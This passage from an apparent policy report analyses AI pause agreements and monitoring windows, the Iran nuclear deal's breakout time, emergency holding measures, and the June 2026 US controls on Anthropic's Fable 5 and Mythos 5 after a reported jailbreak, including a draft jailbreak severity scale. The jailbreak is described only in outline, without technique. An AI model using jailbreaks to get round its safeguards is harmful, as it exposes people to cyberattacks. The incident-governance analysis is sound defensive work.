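Gan assumes, in arbitrary units, that each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and that each expects half of that control unless one breaks out by advancing while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A shared pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

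Now suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that they discover it within a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up in a race worth 1.0. The threat to restart is believable, because racing is worth more to the other country than waiting, which brings only 0.6. If the inspectors find nothing in time, the cheat gets 3.2. On average, then, cheating is worth

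1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−*mw*)

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no more than 2.5, the value of complying. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The Greek letter *ξ* (xi) stands for how tempting a breakout is. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to deter one.

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A shared pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a monitoring rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

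| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0 than pay for that many inspectors.

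If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation can be supported through month 31.8. By then only 4.2 months of the pause remain, which is less time than the follower would need to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up, and the payoffs would no longer apply. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months. The agreement never starts because they have only 12 months on the first day.

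### A one-in-three chance of detection

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating under Gan's payoffs gives only about a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To discover 90 percent of breakouts in time, the countries would need 0.192 findings a month at the start of the pause. That would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even the most monitoring they would accept gives only a 49 percent chance on the first day. If the countries tell the public that the pause is "verified", they should also say which of these levels of monitoring they mean.

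The results depend heavily on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The payoffs assume milder risks than Gan's underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation offers so little benefit that it can be sustained only through month 0.1. A change in the perceived danger in either direction can therefore end an agreement, even if the inspectors and the chips stay the same.

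Gan presents the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The game covers one review period, so it leaves out the prospect of renewing the agreement, which might make cooperation easier. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs only money, although opening data centres to a rival can threaten a country's security. Even when monitoring is good enough, both sides racing remains a stable outcome (an equilibrium), as in Carlsmith's example.

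In the model, a breakout also counts as a success once the follower passes the leader's frozen system. But in Gan's calibration, a leader that observed the whole pause while the follower cheated from the first day would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for an attack. The general result that the window shrinks as research capacity grows is much more reliable than the specific figure of month 18.9.

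### What lengthens the window

A faster response lets cooperation last much longer. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can be sustained only through month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Preparing for a restart would recover that time, although a country that is visibly ready to restart may look as if it intends to.

The countries can also make the pause more valuable by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this could cut the assumed chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The shortest workable window then falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation can be supported through month 25.5.

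Slowing the follower's catch-up also works. If better security halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the initial catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting chips, raises it to 13.5 months. However, a follower might refuse to sign an agreement that holds it back more than the leader. Limiting new chips for both would be fairer and would address the cause, since the window stops shrinking if research capacity stops growing. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation could be sustained only through month 10.9.

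A shorter pause is another solution. If the pause lasted 25 months instead of 36, the leader would restart before a follower that started cheating after month 18.9 could catch up. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China.

These measures may not be enough between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for unless monitoring became cheaper. If the rivals are level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is useless. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, cooperation can be sustained through month 12.4.

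### The one-year target in the Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran built it around the time available to respond to a breach. Under the deal, which it signed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators measured the programme by its "breakout time", the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), which argues for the deal, breakout time was two to three months before the talks and about 12 months under the deal.

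Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, later explained that a year was meant to give other countries enough time "to generate an international response". The following limits produced that one-year period.

| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | 6,104 first-generation machines, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
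| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent, against about 90 percent for weapons | 15 years |
| Advanced centrifuges | A few types, for testing only | 10 years |

Breakout time depends on how fast a country can enrich uranium and how much enrichment it has already done. According to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, Iran's permitted stock of enriched uranium was only about a quarter of what it would have needed to enrich further for one weapon. Iran would therefore have had to start largely from raw uranium, and it would have had to do so with slow machines.

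Breakout time was based on Iran using its declared plants, although American officials thought it more likely to use secret ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The measure could therefore make the window for a response look longer than it was. It could also make the window look shorter, because it left out the work of building a weapon. American intelligence agencies thought that would take about a year, though Iran could do it while enriching the uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* adds that Iran was very unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, and that making several would take longer. Still, breakout time was easy to explain, and a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it had helped in "selling" the deal politically.

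This window would also have shrunk even if everyone had complied, because the limits were due to expire, starting in January 2026. Three months before the parties finalised the deal, Obama acknowledged in an interview that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges might have cut breakout time "almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). He said that the world would by then know far more about Iran's programme, and that a future president would have the same options as he had.

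### The case for and against the American exit

On 5 March 2018, Yukiya Amano, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told its board that Iran was implementing its commitments and that inspectors had visited every site they needed to. On 8 May, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear deal. Amano confirmed the next day, in *Déclaration de Yukiya Amano*, that Iran was still implementing its commitments.

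Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, argued that Iran could be close to a breakout within a short time even if it fully complied with the deal, and did not base his case on a breach of its limits. He called the expiry dates "totally unacceptable". He said that sanctions relief had helped Iran pay for missiles and militias, which the deal did not restrict, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also cited documents published by Israel a week earlier as proof that Iran had lied about seeking nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme until late 2003.

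Critics of the exit could point to Amano's reports and argue that the first limits behind the one-year target would not expire for more than seven years. Illinois Public Media's *Trump* (2018) reports that the leaders of Britain, France and Germany urged all sides to keep implementing the deal. Iran did so for another year, then argued that the remaining parties could not make up for the benefits it had lost. From July 2019 inspectors found it exceeding the limits, and its breakout time fell quickly.

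| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Under the deal | At least 12 months |
| December 2020 | 3 to 4 months |
| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

Iran had learned to run better centrifuges, so State Department officials thought that going back to the deal would have increased its breakout time, but not to the full year.

Trump was right that breakout time would eventually shrink under the deal. That was a good reason to negotiate longer limits before 2026, but a poor reason to leave in 2018, because leaving made it shrink years sooner. Defenders of the exit can reply that Iran chose to exceed the limits, and nobody can know whether it would have kept to them until 2026. Their stronger arguments are about missiles, militias and money, which breakout time doesn't measure.

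The exit also exposed an assumption about future American governments. In the 2015 interview, Obama was confident that no successor would question a president's power to make such agreements. A promise that would be credible if a government's aims stayed fixed may not be credible when its leaders can change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift problem."

### The return of sanctions, and the position in 2026

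The deal's planned response to an Iranian violation was "snapback", a procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Any participant could start it by reporting a serious violation. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Russia or China could not block them with a veto. The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but the attempt failed because the remaining parties argued that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

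Britain, France and Germany started snapback on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the procedure would have expired. China, Russia and Iran still dispute that the three countries had the right to use snapback, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

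The procedure worked as its designers intended, but they had designed it for a one-year window. By May 2025, Iran could probably have enriched enough uranium for a weapon in less than a week, while snapback took 30 days and the sanctions would have needed much longer to have any effect.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. By November 2025 the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium at the affected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025). A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026. In a June memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but in September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection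 obligations. In mid-November inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had kept them out of the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes.

The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon. Before June 2025 it could likely have built warheads within six months, according to the Arms Control Association. American intelligence agencies estimated afterwards that it would need up to a year, and they had not changed that estimate by May 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. But the time left to respond also depends on how soon someone notices the work, and inspectors had been at Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes. A six-month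 effort that inspectors discovered in the first week would leave more than five months to respond, compared with two months for a year-long effort that nobody noticed until the tenth month. American agencies have said they could detect a weapons effort by other means, so losing that access may matter less than this comparison suggests.

A short response window was dangerous for Iran as well. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) finds that being close to a weapon did not deter the attacks on Iran, which became less secure from 2023 to 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. This is a correlation in one country during a regional war, but it is consistent with the idea that governments have a reason to attack before a breakout starts if they expect to have no time to answer it.

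Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on a similar threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they expect rival states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Sabotage could buy time without restarting a dangerous race, which Gan's leader must do. But the Iranian case suggests that an attacked country may shut out the inspectors whom other countries need to detect its next attempt.

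### Recomputing the window at every review

Reviewers who check only for compliance would miss the problem in both cases. Gan's follower is complying at month 24, and Iran was complying in 2018, when the expiry dates were already fixed. At each review, reviewers should also estimate how long a breakout would now take and how quickly the others could discover and answer it.

For the held model, suppose the rival starts a secret training effort the day after an audit. Each later audit has an independent 60 percent chance of discovering the effort. Confirming a finding takes one month, and hospitals then need four months for repairs.

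| Review | Months the rival would need | Months left for discovery | Chance of discovery in time with quarterly audits | With monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 60% | 99% |
| After one year | 7 | 2 | 0% | 84% |
| After two years | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

At the first yearly review, the parties should switch to monthly audits even though nobody has broken a rule. At the second, more audits can't help unless the hospitals have used the two years to make most of the repairs and could finish the rest in a month. In that case, three months are left for discovery, and monthly audits have a 94 percent chance of success.

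The parties can use the number of months left to discover a breach as an indicator with its own threshold. If the estimate falls below three months, for instance, audits could automatically become monthly, and the parties could meet within 14 days to decide how to speed up the response. The evaluators should base the estimate on the rival's current chips and the best current training methods. They should also time the response in a rehearsal, since a plan that takes four months on paper may take six in practice.

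The weakest assumption in the table is that each audit has an independent chance of success. If the rival trains its model in an undeclared data centre, inspectors who visit only declared ones will miss it every time. The evaluators should therefore make a separate estimate for a hidden programme, using evidence such as chip sales and electricity use, and the parties should plan around whichever window is shorter.

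## Responding to a sudden shock

A yearly review can catch a response window that shrinks over months, but a sudden shock leaves the parties only days to respond. When the botched software update shuts down the clinics, nobody can redo the held model's threat assessment before the ministers' Friday deadline. The owner and the regulator can instead follow a procedure they wrote before anyone was frightened.

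### The first two weeks

| When | What the parties do | In the clinics' case |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Confirm the report: establish who saw what, and have a second team try to reproduce it | The owner's logs show no contact between the model and the clinics |
| Day 2 | Compare the confirmed facts with each entry in the threat assessment | Only the entry for scale of harm might change, if the clinics stay shut for weeks |
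| Day 3 | If the facts call for it, take the narrowest measure that would help, ending on day 14 | They take no measure and publish their reasons |
| Day 3 | Name the reviewers and the evidence that would lift the measure | The evaluators agree to study the outage |
| Day 14 | Let the measure end unless the reviewers find in writing that the reason for it remains | The evaluators revise the entry or leave it |

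If the owner receives a report that someone is currently using the model to attack a hospital, the owner should cut off access first and confirm the report afterwards.

The official who ordered a measure shouldn't review it, because lifting it early can look like admitting a mistake. On the day the parties impose a measure, they should also write down what evidence would justify lifting it. Otherwise the owner can't tell what to repair, and the regulator can keep adding new demands.

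A holding measure can rest on weaker evidence than a lasting restriction, because it only has to last until someone has checked the report. Let *q* be the chance that the report is right, *h* the daily harm if it is right and nobody acts, and *c* the daily cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile when *qh* is greater than *c*, or

*q* > *c*/*h*

Suppose a tester reports a way past the held model's filters, and the parties think there is a 20 percent chance that the report is right. A real gap would do 10 units of harm a day, while suspending every user does 1, so suspension is justified when the chance of a real gap is above 10 percent. The parties therefore suspend all users, and a second team spends three days trying to reproduce the result. The team would reproduce 90 percent of real gaps and wrongly report success for 5 percent of false ones. If it reports success, the chance that the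 gap is real rises to about 82 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2.6 percent and the suspension should end.

If the owner could switch off only the affected function, at a loss of 0.2 a day, the threshold would be 2 percent. The parties could then act on a report with much less evidence and keep the function off a few days longer while they checked again.

### How alarm spreads

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can reinforce itself in a group, a process they called an availability cascade. A few people voice a fear, and others who know little about the subject take the talk as evidence and repeat it. Some people have doubts but keep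 quiet to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, and campaigners who understand the process can encourage it.

One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 a television programme presented it as a serious cancer risk to children. Schools stopped serving apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from sale within months. The Environmental Protection Agency had estimated a much lower risk than the campaigners, though it was also moving to ban Alar.

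An information cascade can start among officials as easily as among the public. If the first two evaluators to speak think the contained model caused the outage, the third may go along with them, and the minister then hears three opinions based on only two people's evidence. The evaluators should therefore write down their estimates separately before they talk.

Fear also makes people less sensitive to probability. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. Some students faced a 1 percent chance and others a 99 percent chance.

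| Median payment to avoid | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance became 99 times as large, the amount students said they would pay to avoid the cash loss rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the electric shock rose by less than half. These were students making hypothetical payments, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to ministers. People do seem to behave similarly when the stakes are real. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks, because many drove instead of flying.

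### When the alarm is informative

A strong reaction to an accident is not always a bias. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that people read an accident as a signal of what could follow. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm because everybody understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse ones could come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it exposed faults in operator training and control rooms. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that a cascade can draw attention to a danger that officials have neglected.

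One event should change an estimate more when people knew less beforehand. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the held model's new filters are good, with a gap appearing once in ten years on average, and a 10 percent chance that they are poor, with a gap appearing once a year on average. If a gap appears in the first month, the chance that the filters are poor rises to about 52 percent. If the filters already had a 20-year record with two gaps, a third would hardly change the estimate.

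The parties can also learn from the outage at the clinics, although the model did not cause it. If hospitals planned for a few days without computers and the clinics take three weeks to recover, an attack using the model would do more harm than the parties assumed. The recovery time, not the headlines, would then be a reason to revise one entry and perhaps to restrict the model further.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

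On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners for defensive security work and put Fable 5 on general sale with much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) and told Anthropic.

The report reached the government almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leader of the government's response to Mythos. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes.

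Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody.

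Lutnick's letter justified the controls by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The next day, the presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that officials then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyber weapon could hardly be a minor flaw, and said the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

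Trust was already low. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. As with the ABM Treaty, the shock helped bring about a decision that some officials already wanted.

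Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without a jailbreak. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later, wider tests, every other model Anthropic tried, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

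That comparison was the right test, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the company with the most to lose ran it, and the government published no comparison of its own. Anthropic had also helped create the alarm. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

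Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, as first reported in Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list at any time, and it was not clear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order made some sense because the institutions approved to use Mythos 5 were a known group, while anyone could buy Fable 5.

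Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The department removed the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

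### Export law as the tool

Under American export law, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under a separate rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

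It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the user receives only answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible but points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet applied the order to every foreigner. The department's best reply is that a rival could extract some of the technology by training its own model on Fable's answers. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because, under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing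 it.

The law also fitted the danger badly. If a jailbreak helps criminals break into computers, American criminals are as worrying as foreign ones, but the order left Americans free to use the model. In practice it affected them too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. It also shut out British hospitals, which had done nothing to cause concern, and any foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped with the repair. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the difficulty to laws that regulate things crossing borders, when this dispute was about access to a service.

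In the government's defence, it had no better law to use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticises the order's unprecedented breadth but concedes that, without broader AI safety rules, the department may have had no option but to send private letters to individual companies. Ordinary rulemaking would have taken far too long if the weakness had been as serious as Sacks believed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute.

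### The June response against the procedure

| Step | In place before 12 June | Made up on the way | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the report | Government testing before release, but no agreed process for a reported jailbreak | A joint review by Anthropic, Amazon and officials | Anthropic's promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks |
| Compare it with recorded assumptions | Anthropic's warning at launch that people would find some jailbreaks | Anthropic's tests of other models | A draft severity scale |
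| Take a limited measure with an expiry date | Nothing | A ban on all foreign users "until further notice" | The department's right to bring controls back |
| Name a reviewer | Nobody | The department that had issued the order | The same department |
| Say what would lift the measure | Nothing | A repair, then broader promises about future models | No published standard |

Anthropic's warning at launch could have been useful. The company had written that probably no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably eventually find even a universal one, which opens up a wide range of harmful abilities. It had designed its safeguards to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to keep other jailbreaks narrow. Its assumptions therefore allowed for a narrow jailbreak, but not for a universal one that was easy to produce. The two sides disagreed about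 how serious this jailbreak was and had no agreed test to settle the question.

The government did well to act within a day of hearing about a possibly serious danger, loosen the controls in steps, and end them in under three weeks. But it chose a measure that imposed a very heavy daily burden before anyone had publicly compared Fable 5 with other models. Under the rule for holding measures, a heavy burden requires strong evidence. Blocking the affected requests for everyone while both sides checked the report would have required much less evidence.

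The terms for ending the controls were also broader than the problem. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on releases of future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Neither side said what kind of jailbreak would count as such a change. Lutnick said in his public statement that his department had worked "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The president's order had ruled out compulsory approval of new models four weeks earlier, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* had already pointed out this contradiction.

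The government now has fewer legal tools. A rule that took effect on 19 November removed the Biden administration's standing export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The administration had never enforced that control, but without it the next emergency order is more likely to be another letter to one company. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* urges Congress to define each agency's role by statute and put CAISI in charge of evaluation.

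### Severity classes

A severity class describes how serious an incident is in terms that people agreed on before it happened. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would judge its severity by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and when the model works independently, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could reproduce it. The response would match the severity, ranging from a simple repair to checking users' identities to cutting off public access.

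Anthropic published a draft scale with five classes after the June episode.

| Class | Severity |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None (for information only) |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each class is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily attackers could find the technique. They add the scores to get a provisional class, which they may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools provide goes straight into CJS-0.

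The June jailbreak belonged at or near CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, but near the top of the scale by Sacks's, since he said it gave people the abilities of a restricted cyber weapon. They therefore disagreed almost entirely about the first score, which neutral testers could have checked in a few days by giving the same tasks to several models.

The scale suits Anthropic's argument rather well. One drawback is that its capability scores fall as other companies' models improve. If ten developers each released a model with the same weakness, every new jailbreak would score zero because the other nine models offered the same help. The combined danger might still be large, so the parties should also record how much harm the ability could do by itself. A severity class is useful in an emergency only if someone has tied it to a response. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix at once for the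 most severe class, but the draft gives no class at which a government would restrict a model.

Early ratings can also be badly wrong. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan's regulator first rated the accident at 4. It raised the rating to 5 a week after the tsunami and to 7 on 12 April. A first rating should therefore have its own review date.

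### Germany and Britain after Fukushima

In the autumn of 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years, partly undoing a phase-out that an earlier government had passed in 2002. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The next day the government announced that the seven oldest reactors would close for those three months. An eighth was already out of service.

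Two reviews followed. The Reactor Safety Commission, a body of technical experts, reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though some could not withstand the crash of a large aircraft. An ethics commission then recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, while acknowledging that the accident had changed how people saw the risk, not the risk itself. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by a large majority to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

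Britain's energy secretary, Chris Huhne, asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, what the Fukushima accident meant for British plants. Weightman's interim report in May and final report in October found no reason to curtail their operation. Britain was very unlikely to suffer such an earthquake and tsunami, and its reactors had different designs. He still made 38 recommendations, including that operators review their flood defences and their ability to cope with a long loss of power. The reactors kept running, and in July Parliament approved a policy that listed eight sites for new ones.

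Bettina Wittneben compared the two countries in 2012 and suggested five reasons for the difference. Germany had state elections coming, its media covered the accident differently, its people had more faith in renewable energy, its anti-nuclear movement had deep roots in the Cold War, and Germans felt culturally closer to Japan. Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Richard Lemke later studied news coverage in four countries. German and Swiss journalists linked Fukushima to their own countries' reactors much more often than British and French journalists did. Of the four countries, only Germany and Switzerland decided to give up nuclear power.

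These studies cover only four countries, which is too few to separate the causes. Journalists may have shaped opinion or written for readers who already disliked nuclear power. The elections explain why Merkel acted quickly better than why she kept the policy, since she kept it even after her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens two weeks later. Germany could also return to its 2002 phase-out, which it had weakened only months before. In Britain, both the Conservatives and Labour wanted new reactors, so neither stood to gain from turning against them.

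Merkel was unusually open about what had changed. She told the Bundestag in June 2011 that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she believed such an accident would not happen in a country with high safety standards, and then it happened in Japan. Her change of position was partly a new estimate of the risk and partly a decision to tolerate less of it. The temporary closure of the reactors was the weaker part of the German response. The government ordered it before the experts had reported and, as in June 2026, officials in a hurry stretched an existing law, in this case one meant for safety hazards at particular plants. German courts later ruled that the order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful.

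The policy was also expensive. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion for lost output and wasted investment. Stephen Jarvis and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that the phase-out had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mostly because coal plants replaced much of the lost power. Supporters of the phase-out reply that it removed the risk of a rare disaster and helped renewable energy grow. Nobody has shown that Britain's choice was safer, because more than a decade without a major accident is weak evidence about events this rare.

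### Whether expiry dates work

Germany's suspension was set to expire after three months, but none of the eight reactors ever restarted. Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was due to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000 and 2001.

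The USA PATRIOT Act is the best-documented example. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date.

| When | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Set the 16 powers to expire at the end of 2005 |
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Passed two short extensions while it argued |
| March 2006 | Made 14 powers permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009 |
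| December 2009 to May 2011 | Passed four more extensions, the last to June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let the two powers lapse for a day, then renewed them with new limits |
| November 2019 | Extended them to March 2020 |
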